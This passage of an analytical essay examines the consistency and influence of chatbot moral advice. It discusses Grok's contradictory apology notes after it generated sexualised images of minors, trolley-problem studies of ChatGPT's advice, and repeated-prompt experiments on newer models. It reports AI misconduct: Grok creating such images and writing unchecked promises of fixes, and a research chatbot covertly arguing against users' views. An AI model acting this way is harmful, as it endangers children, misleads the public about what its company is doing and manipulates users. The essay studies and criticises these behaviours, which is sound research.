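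Believing that the images were wrong would not amount to remorse either, because a person can know she has done wrong and not care. If Grok had a settled view, at least one of its two notes was insincere, and readers can't tell which from the texts. But the two notes don't prove that it lacked a view, since a speechwriter could write both and still have one. As with the Guardian's column, a fairer test would ask an open question. It would also check whether Grok refused the next request for such an image.

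The argument that Grok lacked the standing to make amends is almost unaffected. Whatever Grok believed, it could not compensate anyone or decide what safeguards xAI would build. It could at most offer to refuse such requests in future. If it had then refused them consistently because it judged them wrong, it would be harder to maintain that better behaviour shows no change of heart. Magnus and colleagues themselves expect that later chatbots may be able to signal credibly that they will avoid repeating an error.

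Standing also explains the difference between January's note and July's statement better than feelings do. A company doesn't feel guilt, but it can still apologise because it can accept blame, change its product, pay for the damage and be held to its promises. If xAI wrote the July statement, the apology came from a company that could do all of this, whether or not it was sincere.

### Reporting what Grok wrote

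The reporters have a reasonable defence. The notes appeared on the account the company seems to have used for its last big apology, and xAI wouldn't say who had written them. The apology drew more than five million views, according to Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children*, so it was newsworthy no matter who wrote it. Its central admission was also true. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), a later version of the agency's story, says its reporters identified several cases in which Grok created sexualised images of children.

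Even the promise of action may have been partly true. Techdirt saw no evidence that xAI was changing anything, and noted that Grok was still producing sexualised images several days later. But the count it cites was of images of women, and when the Daily Beast checked Grok's recent output on Friday, it found no sexualised images of minors. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that some of the offending images had been taken down.

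Nobody could learn this from Grok. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from the chatbot between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. X did not restrict image generation on the account to paying users until 8 January, six days after the chatbot wrote of urgent fixes. Musk's denial on 14 January covered a narrower category of image than the one described in the note. Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it* quotes the same post, in which he wrote that Grok doesn't generate images spontaneously, "only according to users' requests". Grok also wrote its apologies only when users asked for them.

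The later Reuters story handles this well. It leaves out the chatbot's statements and relies on what reporters could check for themselves. An outlet that wanted to keep the notes could have followed Gizmodo, which told readers that the apology came "at the prompting of a user, not issued by xAI". A fuller version might read:

xAI's chatbot Grok generated an apology for producing a sexualised image of minors when a user asked for "a heartfelt apology note", and a refusal to apologise when a user asked for "a defiant non-apology". xAI has not said whether either response reflects the company's position. It answered questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Reuters has found several cases in which Grok created sexualised images of minors.

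The reply about urgent fixes needs more care, because it contains a claim about what people at xAI were doing. A reporter could write that the chatbot had generated a reply promising fixes and that xAI would not confirm it. The headline "xAI won't say whether it is fixing Grok" would have been accurate on 2 January.

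## Readers who followed ChatGPT's contradictory moral advice

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether its advice changed people's moral judgments. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they report that people's judgments leaned towards whichever side the chatbot had happened to argue, even when they knew that a chatbot had written the advice. The Guardian and Grok cases don't show whether the text changed anyone's mind.

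### One question, two answers

On 14 December 2022 the researchers asked ChatGPT several versions of one question, including "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?", starting a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against it, and the researchers kept three of each. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the answers as random. But because the researchers reworded the question, they could not tell how much of the contradiction came from the rewording and how much from asking again.

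A week later, the researchers showed ChatGPT's answers to members of the public. Each participant read one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger.

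Each participant read the case and saw a screenshot of one of the six answers. Some read that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others read that it came from a "moral advisor". All participants then said whether the sacrifice was right. The study had 24 conditions, which combined two cases, two directions of advice, two named sources and three versions of each answer.

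The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents and analysed the 767 who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. A follow-up by the same team, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), gives the shares who approved of pushing the stranger:

| Named source | Advice in favour | Advice against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
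| "Moral advisor" | 72% | 17% | 55 points |

With either source, the majority view depended on which answer people had read. Advice from either source also influenced people's judgments in the switch case.

### What readers believed about themselves

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Krügel and colleagues conclude that users underestimate its influence, but the 80% figure alone doesn't show this. If 44% of people would have approved of pushing the stranger without advice, the advice had to raise approval by 19 points in one group and lower it by 19 points in the other to produce the ChatGPT results in the table. It could have done so while leaving 81% of judgments unchanged, close to the 80% that participants reported.

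The researchers also used these replies to work out how each person claimed they would have judged without advice. These hypothetical judgments still differed between the two groups in the direction of the advice, in both cases and with both sources. They would have been about the same if the people swayed by the advice were the ones who admitted it. With ChatGPT named, the gap did not measurably shrink. The number of people who admitted to a change may therefore have been about right, but many of them were apparently not the ones the advice had swayed.

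Participants also had a higher opinion of themselves than of each other. Only 67% thought that other participants would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

### Why naming the chatbot gave little protection

Readers could learn from the label that a chatbot had written the advice, but each person saw only one answer, so they could not know that the same chatbot had also argued the opposite. Pablo Haya, a computational linguist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), pointed out that the study did not report how much participants knew about how ChatGPT produces its answers. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a well-read machine without emotions might take the label as a recommendation.

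Readers can also judge an argument without caring who made it. The argument that five deaths are worse than one is equally strong whether it comes from a chatbot or a philosopher. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a model-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Nearly everyone believed the label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference.

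Warnings work better when they give readers a reason to distrust the text. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that people can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that its output may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in political attitudes by about 48%. Telling people which side the model's text would support added no measurable protection. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages suggesting that ChatGPT was biased towards the other political party reduced its influence by 28%.

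The label in the trolley experiment may have helped somewhat, however. In the bridge case, the advice's effect was 17 points smaller when readers knew it came from ChatGPT, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Krügel and colleagues describe the effects as "almost the same", which fits the switch case but is too strong for the bridge case. A larger sample could have shown whether the label helped.

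### The missing participants and the missing control group

The researchers excluded 1,084 people, or 59% of those recruited, for failing comprehension questions after they had read the advice and made their judgments. The researchers had planned this because they wanted to study people who knew who had advised them and what the advice was. But excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

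Two participants might both skim an answer in favour of pushing the stranger. One already approves of pushing him, later guesses that the advice agreed with her, and stays in the analysis. The other disapproves, also guesses that the advice agreed with her, gets the question wrong and is excluded. The remaining participants would then seem to have followed the advice even if it had no effect. With so many exclusions, this could account for a good part of the gap. The paper reports judgments only for the 767 participants who stayed in the analysis, so its readers cannot check.

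The 38-point gap shows that the two kinds of advice led to different judgments. Because every condition included advice, it doesn't show whether the argument for pushing made people more likely to approve of it, the argument against made them less likely to, or both.

Ikeda tried to fill this gap in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024). He first asked 111 people in Japan for their judgments without advice. About half (50.5%) approved of diverting the trolley, and 22.5% approved of pushing someone off the bridge. He then gave 1,814 other people advice written by GPT-4, attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. Judgments about diverting the trolley moved towards the advice under both attributions. Judgments about pushing someone off the bridge didn't move significantly, and with about a hundred people per condition, Ikeda would probably have detected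 a difference as large as the one found among Americans.

Ikeda also tested two decisions that had nothing to do with trolleys:

| Decision | Advice that moved people | Advice that had little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 yen now or 100,000 yen in a year | Expert, in either direction; ChatGPT, for waiting | ChatGPT, for taking the money now |
| A male surgeon with 20 years' experience or a female surgeon with 30 | Either source, for the man | Either source, for the woman |

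Most people already preferred the more experienced woman, so advice to choose her could change fewer minds. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may do little to overcome strong negative feelings, such as the horror of pushing someone off a bridge. This would explain his own bridge result but not the American one, where the bridge advice reversed the majority view. He also suggests cultural differences as a possible explanation. His control group is a weakness because it came from an earlier survey in which each person answered all four questions and several other questionnaires.

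Other experiments avoid the problem by asking people for their judgment both before and after the advice. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged both trolley cases and then read a model's argument against their own answer. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch case and 37% in the bridge case. The experiment didn't compare the model's arguments with human advice, so it doesn't show that a model is unusually persuasive. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) had a control group. Compared with that group, people who talked with a model set up to stress moral duties leaned more towards duty afterwards, and people who talked with a utilitarian model leaned more towards outcomes.

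These results make it likely that a model's advice influences moral judgments, even if the exclusions exaggerated the original figures. They don't explain why Ikeda's bridge advice failed.

### Advice without reasons

ChatGPT's moral advice influenced readers at least as much without an argument as with one, which suggests that the arguments were not what persuaded them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports an experiment with 1,269 people in May 2023. Some read advice with an argument, and others read only a recommendation for or against the sacrifice. Among those who read only a recommendation, 77% approved of the sacrifice when the advice favoured it and 23% when the advice opposed it. Among those who also read an argument, the shares were 70% and 27%.

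The researchers suggest that when neither option in a dilemma is attractive, following advice spares people the effort and discomfort of choosing. People may follow the advice first and then find it plausible because they followed it.

Two of Ikeda's findings fit this account. The advice in his study swayed people in the switch case, where people without advice split almost evenly. People who generally worry about making wrong decisions were also more likely to say that the advice had changed their answer, whereas trust in AI made no measurable difference. But the worry explained very little of the variation between people, and this measure relied on participants' own reports of what had influenced them.

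Participants may also have followed the advice in the screenshot because they thought the researchers wanted them to, or because they answered quickly with the last thing they had read. The survey took five minutes and paid $1.25, so they had little reason to think hard. Advice given without reasons also worked, but that doesn't prove people ignored reasons, because the reasons on both sides of this case are easy to supply. Anybody told that the sacrifice is right can guess that the reason is that it saves more people.

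The account would be easier to test if people could decline to choose. Those who wanted to escape the dilemma might then do so and ignore the advice. But advice may make people less willing to admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect for questions where the researchers paid for accuracy. In the trolley experiments, people had to pick a side, so some of those who followed the advice may have had no view of their own to give up.

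Reasons do affect whether people agree with a model's answer, at least for some questions. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answer. When the answer was correct and had no links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2%. Agreement with wrong answers also rose, from 78.2% to 82.8%. Explanations may have mattered here because readers needed the details to decide whether to believe a factual answer, whereas readers of moral advice already know the main arguments.

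### When readers can see the contradiction

Krügel and colleagues doubted that users would discover ChatGPT's inconsistency by using it repeatedly. Later studies suggest that some people do notice contradictions but disagree about what they mean.

In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), the same assistant gave people opposite recommendations. Sixty-two American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives, with two extreme options and three compromises. After they chose, their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer. The robot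 and the human had nearly the same influence.

The adviser evidently kept some credibility after its first recommendation, though the cadets who returned to their original answer may have welcomed an excuse to do so. Some cadets may also have changed their minds on their own, since the experiment had no group that answered three times without advice. The experiment still suggests that opposing recommendations can partly cancel out when the same person receives both, which Krügel's participants never did.

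In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), nineteen people at a university saw one GPT-4 answer to a question in some parts of a session and ten answers to the same question in others. The number of answers made no significant difference to their trust in the model, although with so few people the study could have missed a real effect. In interviews, one participant who had seen ten conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that "it has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, thought the variety showed how much the model knew. A third, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, said that a person's answers would also vary if they were asked ten times.

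The third participant has a point. Two different suggestions for a better working week may both be useful, unlike two different answers to a logic puzzle, which cannot both be right. But variation in advice can also hide a conflict, as when one answer recommends strict working hours and another recommends flexibility.

A chatbot can lose some credibility by giving way to the user. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), one participant found a chatbot unreliable "because it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". Only two people who talked to that chatbot complained about this, while three found it pushy or rigid. On average, participants trusted a balanced chatbot more than one that argued against them.

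Readers have a better chance of catching a wrong answer when it contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve wrong explanations happened to do so. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. Because there were only three such explanations and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

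No participant in these experiments was told, before deciding, that the same model had given someone else the opposite advice. Krügel and colleagues could have tested the effect of knowing this by showing some participants two of ChatGPT's conflicting answers side by side. They and Haya both recommend a similar step, asking a chatbot for arguments on the other side. This seems sensible, but users will only do it if they suspect they need to.

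### Advice in ordinary use

In the trolley experiments, everyone read the advice immediately before answering. A chatbot in daily use has fewer opportunities to advise people right before they decide. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot the researchers had built. For eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on it. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

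The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Measured as support for a $1,500 monthly payment, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero. Four in ten users in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned. That only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did see the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

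Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved an average of 3.5 points towards its measured political position, but the researchers detected no effect when the same models were not steered.

These results are evidence against the idea that a chatbot's passing remarks will greatly change its users' politics. They are weaker evidence about someone who asks a chatbot whether to tell his sister a secret, because he has raised the subject himself and wants an answer. His situation is more like the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment than the covert one.

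Even advice that people ask for and admire may not change their decisions. In Maier, Wong and colleagues' *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with a current version of ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

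The chatbot's advice helps to explain why. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to the charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount to donate, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues attribute this to the model accommodating the user's perspective. An adviser that adapts to each user is less likely to push everyone's decisions in the same direction. The researchers also could not have predicted from the 20 identical answers what the model would tell a person who wanted to keep most of the money.

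### Influenced, misled or led to a worse judgment

Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "corrupts" its users' moral judgment. This conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence. The advice influences a reader if it changes her judgment. She is misled about its source if she has a false belief about that source, such as that the advice expresses a settled view. The advice worsens her judgment if she ends up further from the truth, or with poorer reasons, than she would have without it.

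The trolley experiment and the later studies that had controls or earlier judgments for comparison support the claim that the advice influenced readers. The size of the effect is uncertain and clearly varies with the question.

The experiment does not show that ChatGPT misled readers about who wrote the advice. The analysis of the ChatGPT conditions included only people who knew that a chatbot had advised them. Other readers had a false belief about the author because the researchers had told them that the text came from a moral adviser. Readers who knew about the chatbot may still have assumed that it held the view it argued for, or that it would give the next person the same advice, but nobody asked them. They could also have followed the advice without assuming either, because they liked the argument or wanted to be done with the question.

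Whether readers' judgments got worse depends on which answer is right. Suppose that 25% of people would approve of pushing the stranger without advice, and that half of all readers see ChatGPT's case for it and half see its case against. At the approval rates in the table, overall approval would rise to 44%. The share with the right answer would then fall from 75% to 56% if pushing him is wrong, or rise from 25% to 44% if pushing him is right. Philosophers have argued about the case for half a century without settling it, so the data can't show whether the advice made readers' judgments worse.

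Krügel and colleagues could reply that the readers' reasons got worse, whatever the right answer is. Two people with the same values would reach opposite verdicts because a chatbot happened to argue opposite sides. This is a good objection to relying on a single answer, and it is stronger because advice without an argument also swayed readers. It is less convincing for people who read an argument, thought about it and changed their minds. Which newspaper column or friend's opinion someone comes across first is also a matter of chance, and people can still learn from it.

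Researchers can measure the harm when a question has a right answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, readers who saw a wrong answer with a consistent explanation got 16.7% of the questions right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants' accuracy on the final question fell from 51% before they talked to an assistant to 47% afterwards. But resisting influence can also do harm. The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was correcting mistaken beliefs, so the people who trusted it less because of its supposed politics kept more of those beliefs.

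## The same moral dilemmas put to newer models thousands of times

The trolley experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl used six answers that ChatGPT gave on one day in 2022. Six answers can show that a chatbot argues both sides, but they are too few to show how often it takes each. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) measured this in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* They sent the switch case and the bridge case 1,000 times each, in separate requests, to the newer OpenAI models GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model.

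The prompt for the switch case began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It then told the model to answer only yes or no and give the number of people who would die. The prompt for the bridge case had the same form. "Yes" meant sacrificing one person to save five, which utilitarians, who judge actions by their outcomes, usually favour.

| Case and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
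|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Bridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Bridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Suppose two people each ask GPT-4o about the switch case once. The chance that the first gets "yes" and the second "no" is 0.415 × 0.307, or about 13%. The reverse is equally likely, so the chance of opposite answers is 2 × 0.415 × 0.307, or about 25%. In nearly half of all pairs, at least one person gets neither "yes" nor "no". When both get a "yes" or "no", they disagree 49% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses.

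Two people who asked o1-mini about the switch case would never have read opposite answers. Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that the model used its extra processing to produce more stable answers. That fits the switch case but not the bridge case, where two people would have had a 16% chance of reading opposite answers from o1-mini and no chance from GPT-4o. Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one wording for each case, so their figures cannot show whether a different wording would have changed o1-mini's answer.

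### Five ways to ask about a lever

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with the original prompts on 5 March 2026. He used the same version of GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, because OpenAI had retired o1-mini. Nine days later he tried other wordings, sending each one 100 times. GPT-4o's answers to the switch case varied enormously:

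| How the prompt put the switch case to GPT-4o | Yes | No | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the case, asked "Should I pull the lever?" | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| The same, but with "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Named the case, asked "Should you pull the lever?" | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| Named the case, asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Described the case in full, asked "Should I pull the lever?" | 100% | 0% | 0% |

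The other three models answered "yes" at least 86% of the time with each of these wordings. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, is not a reasoning model, so a model doesn't need to reason at length to give a steady answer here. But when Himmelreich tried a version in which "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, GPT-4o-mini still said "yes" 91% of the time. Its steady answers seem to reflect a bias towards the word as much as towards the action. With the same prompt, o3-mini switched to "no" every time, as a model that favoured pulling the lever should.

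In the bridge case, GPT-4o answered "no" to pushing the stranger at least 97% of the time in each of the four wordings that Himmelreich tried. When the prompt described the case instead of only naming it, the share of "yes" answers rose from 2% to 71% for o3-mini and from 5% to 43% for o3. GPT-4o-mini never answered that the user should push the stranger when the prompt described the scene, but it answered "yes" 92% of the time when asked whether pushing was morally permissible.

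Himmelreich treats the rewordings as equivalent, but the last of these isn't. A person can think an act is permissible without thinking that anyone should do it, so GPT-4o-mini's two answers don't contradict each other. Describing a case instead of naming it is closer to a true paraphrase, though the name may not specify every detail. In a few of its first-round replies, GPT-4o asked which version of the problem the user meant.

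### Refusing to answer and opposing the act

A model may fail to say "yes" because it takes a position against the act, or because something in the prompt triggers a trained reluctance to give advice about death. Himmelreich calls the second response safety behaviour and argues that it is not evidence of a moral stance. With the original wording, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies. He concludes that its low "yes" rate came from a refusal habit triggered by "Should I", not from a principle against sacrificing one person for five.

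The distinction is useful because a table that reports only the share of "yes" answers doesn't show it. But his account of the trigger doesn't quite fit his results. The full description also ended with "Should I pull the lever?" and produced no refusals, so those words alone can't cause them. They may do so only when the prompt names the case without describing it. Asking "Should you pull the lever?" almost eliminated the refusals, but most of the answers that replaced them were "no", which suggests that the refusals weren't just hiding a settled "yes".

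Himmelreich offers two readings of such results. On the first, GPT-4o has a stable disposition to favour pulling the lever, which some wordings bring out and others obscure. On the second, which he calls eliminativist, the model has no such disposition and constructs an answer from whatever is in the prompt, with different prompts triggering different kinds of reasoning. He says he cannot tell from his data which reading is correct.

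The second reading more easily explains why 59% of people who asked "Should you pull the lever?" would have read "no". Someone who prefers the first reading could reply that this question is about what an AI system itself should do, and that a model might favour the act but not favour doing it itself. That reply is reasonable, but it shows how hard the first reading is to test, because its defenders can explain almost any contradiction by finding a difference between the two questions.

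In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which internal units of a small open model were most active on 54 moral prompts. The descriptions of some prominent units matched the setting of the story, such as its levers and switches, more than its moral content. They propose that a prompt's vocabulary selects a frame and the model generates its answer within that frame, which is a version of the second reading. They didn't alter this activity to see whether the verdict changed, so this is still a hypothesis.

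### The same prompt nine days later

The prompt in the first row of the GPT-4o table also gave different results on different days. The same model version answered "yes" 30.3% of the time on 5 March and 14% of the time on 14 March. The 14 March figure comes from only 100 requests, but chance alone would very rarely produce so large a drop. Within the 5 March session, the rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the requests.

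Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or some other part of the service around the model. OpenAI sends each reply with a code identifying the configuration that produced it, which might have shown whether he was right, but he did not record the codes. He called the result "unnerving". A researcher can specify the model version, the settings and every word of the prompt and still get a different distribution of answers the following week.

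The change would also have misled anyone who measured consistency by counting opposite answers. The chance that two users would read opposite answers was about 25% in Pfeffer and colleagues' data, 13% on 5 March and 5% on 14 March. Two refusals don't count as opposite answers, so the chance fell as GPT-4o declined to give a view more often, even though it had not settled on one.

A much larger experiment helps to separate this kind of drift from ordinary randomness. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 1.35 million requests, mostly in July and August 2026. For three of the models, he sent some identical prompts again days or weeks later:

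| Model, with reasoning off | Time between requests | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Three to fourteen days | 85.6% |

Luna, the newest of the three, changed its answer most often, but its average position across the dilemmas moved by less than 0.001 on a scale from -1 to +1. Its answers matched its earlier ones 82.5% of the time after about three days (from a small sample) and 85.7% of the time after about two weeks, so agreement was no higher over the shorter gap. This looks like resampling, and the answers would probably have varied as much if Huang had asked again a minute later. In GPT-4o's March change, by contrast, the whole distribution moved.

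Huang also saw drift in what models refused to answer. Between two rounds of requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two versions of a dilemma about a vet, although the model's name had not changed. Refusals also depended on the reasoning setting. The model refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate the options in these dilemmas with reasoning off or at low effort, but none when Huang gave it a fixed allowance for reasoning. A refusal that disappears when a setting changes is hard to read as a moral objection, which supports Himmelreich's advice to report refusals separately.

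### Subtracting the effect of repetition

If a model changes its verdict after a story is reworded, it might have changed it anyway. Suppose a researcher rewords 100 stories and the model's verdict changes on 24 of them, but repeating the original prompts would have changed 8. The rewording then explains only about 16 of the changes.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared how often models changed their judgments of Reddit stories after edits with how often they did so when the same story was simply repeated. When a story was repeated unchanged, the four models disagreed with themselves 4% to 13% of the time. Across 129,156 judgments of altered stories, 7.5% flipped after trivial edits, which is within that range, and 24.3% flipped after a change in point of view, which is well above it.

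The comparison is slightly unfair to the edits, because the two rates measure different things. For repetition, the researchers counted a story as unstable if any of three runs differed from the others. For an edit, they compared one new run with the majority of those three, which leaves fewer chances for a difference. If a model gives one verdict with probability p and another with probability q = 1 - p, then:

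chance that three runs disagree = 3pq

chance that a fourth run differs from the majority = pq(1 + 4pq)

The share of verdicts that flip by chance is between one third and two thirds of the disagreement rate over three runs. That rate averaged 8.3% across the models, so about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts flipped by chance. On this estimate, the effect beyond chance was 2 to 5 percentage points for trivial edits and about 19 to 22 for changing the point of view. The main finding still holds, but the trivial edits probably did change some verdicts.

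"Point of view" covers two changes here. In the first, a third person told the story, which flipped 27.3% of verdicts. In the second, the researchers kept the same narrator and only removed the Reddit forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?", which still flipped 21.3%. Much of the effect may therefore come from losing the cues of a familiar kind of Reddit post rather than from sympathy with the narrator.

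The models did not always side with the narrator. In one story, a man worries about his girlfriend's anxiety and questions her decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the stories, 58% of the changes in verdict altered whether the narrator was to blame, so a user would have noticed most of them.

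The models' judgments changed most when they were not asked for a verdict. When they received only the story, with no list of verdicts to choose from, their replies implied a different judgment 55% of the time. They blamed the narrator in 9% of replies, compared with 38% when they had to choose a verdict. The 55% is a rough estimate because another model had to infer the judgments from free-form advice, and human readers doing the same task agreed with each other only 66% of the time. Some of the change also comes from models giving advice without addressing blame.

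Two checks on newer models found little effect from rewording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical dilemmas, using ten paraphrases of each phrase that expressed a value. Paraphrasing changed fewer than 9% of choices on average, and repeating the original wording changed 3%. The difference was not statistically significant, but these figures don't rule out an effect of a few percentage points.

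*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain, and asked four models each paraphrase four times. The models' average choices did not reliably change. This shows that rewording didn't push the models in one direction. It is weaker evidence that individual answers stayed the same, because switches to the dog and to the painting would cancel out in the average.

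### Paraphrase, answer format and order

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models from five companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, first with reasoning off or minimal and then with more reasoning. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions of 90% to 100% of paraphrased scenarios, but there were only ten pairs, so a single flip accounts for the difference between 90% and 100%. A model that changes its verdict on one pair in five on average would still score at least 90% on a ten-pair test more than a third of the time.

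Madur's other figures come from all 100 of his scenarios. When he asked each question three times, the yes/no verdict varied on at most seven scenarios, but three of the five models ran at a temperature of zero, which reduces this kind of variation. Increasing the amount of reasoning changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini and 9% for Qwen3.5. It more often changed the ethical theory the model said it was applying, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. A model can apparently keep its verdict while changing the principle it cites, which makes it harder to treat that principle as the reason for the verdict.

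Even newer models do less well when the form of the answer changes. Someone who approves of a course of action should say "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?" With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to say "no" to both. Huang measured its bias towards "no" at 0.91, where 1 is the largest possible. He varied which answer the prompt listed first, and attributed 0.70 of the bias to the word itself and 0.21 to its position. Asking only one of the two questions would have produced a firm answer that revealed almost nothing about what the model favoured.

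Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's pull by 0.70, and Claude Opus 5 showed only small biases of any kind at its maximum reasoning setting. But Huang tested the ten models in 23 configurations, and 20 still showed at least one measurable bias after a correction for the number of comparisons.

GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased when the answer options were "yes" and "no". When Huang replaced those words with A and B, the model leaned by 0.42 towards whichever letter stood for "yes". The size of the lean also depended on how he reworded the question. When he rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the lean fell to about 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

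The order in which options are presented can also change a model's answers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act of physical harm. A model that weighs wrongs against each other should produce a ranking. If it judges disloyalty worse than cheating and cheating worse than physical harm, but physical harm worse than disloyalty, no ranking fits its answers. The researchers used six sets of examples with each model and presented every pair in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order changed the ranking or where the answers failed to fit one.

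That figure exaggerates how unstable the models were. The seven kinds of wrong make 21 pairs, and one near-tie flipping was enough to count as a change. Some changes were drastic, though. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but as the second least serious when the order was reversed. Wasson and colleagues read each choice from the probabilities of the first token, before any reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

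The researchers' most useful finding for readers of such research is that averages can mislead. When they pooled each model's answers across sets and orders, four of the five models produced a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. This ranking resembled the human pattern but matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Reporting only the average would have credited the models with a hierarchy of values that no single set of answers showed.

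### Evidence for a steadier view

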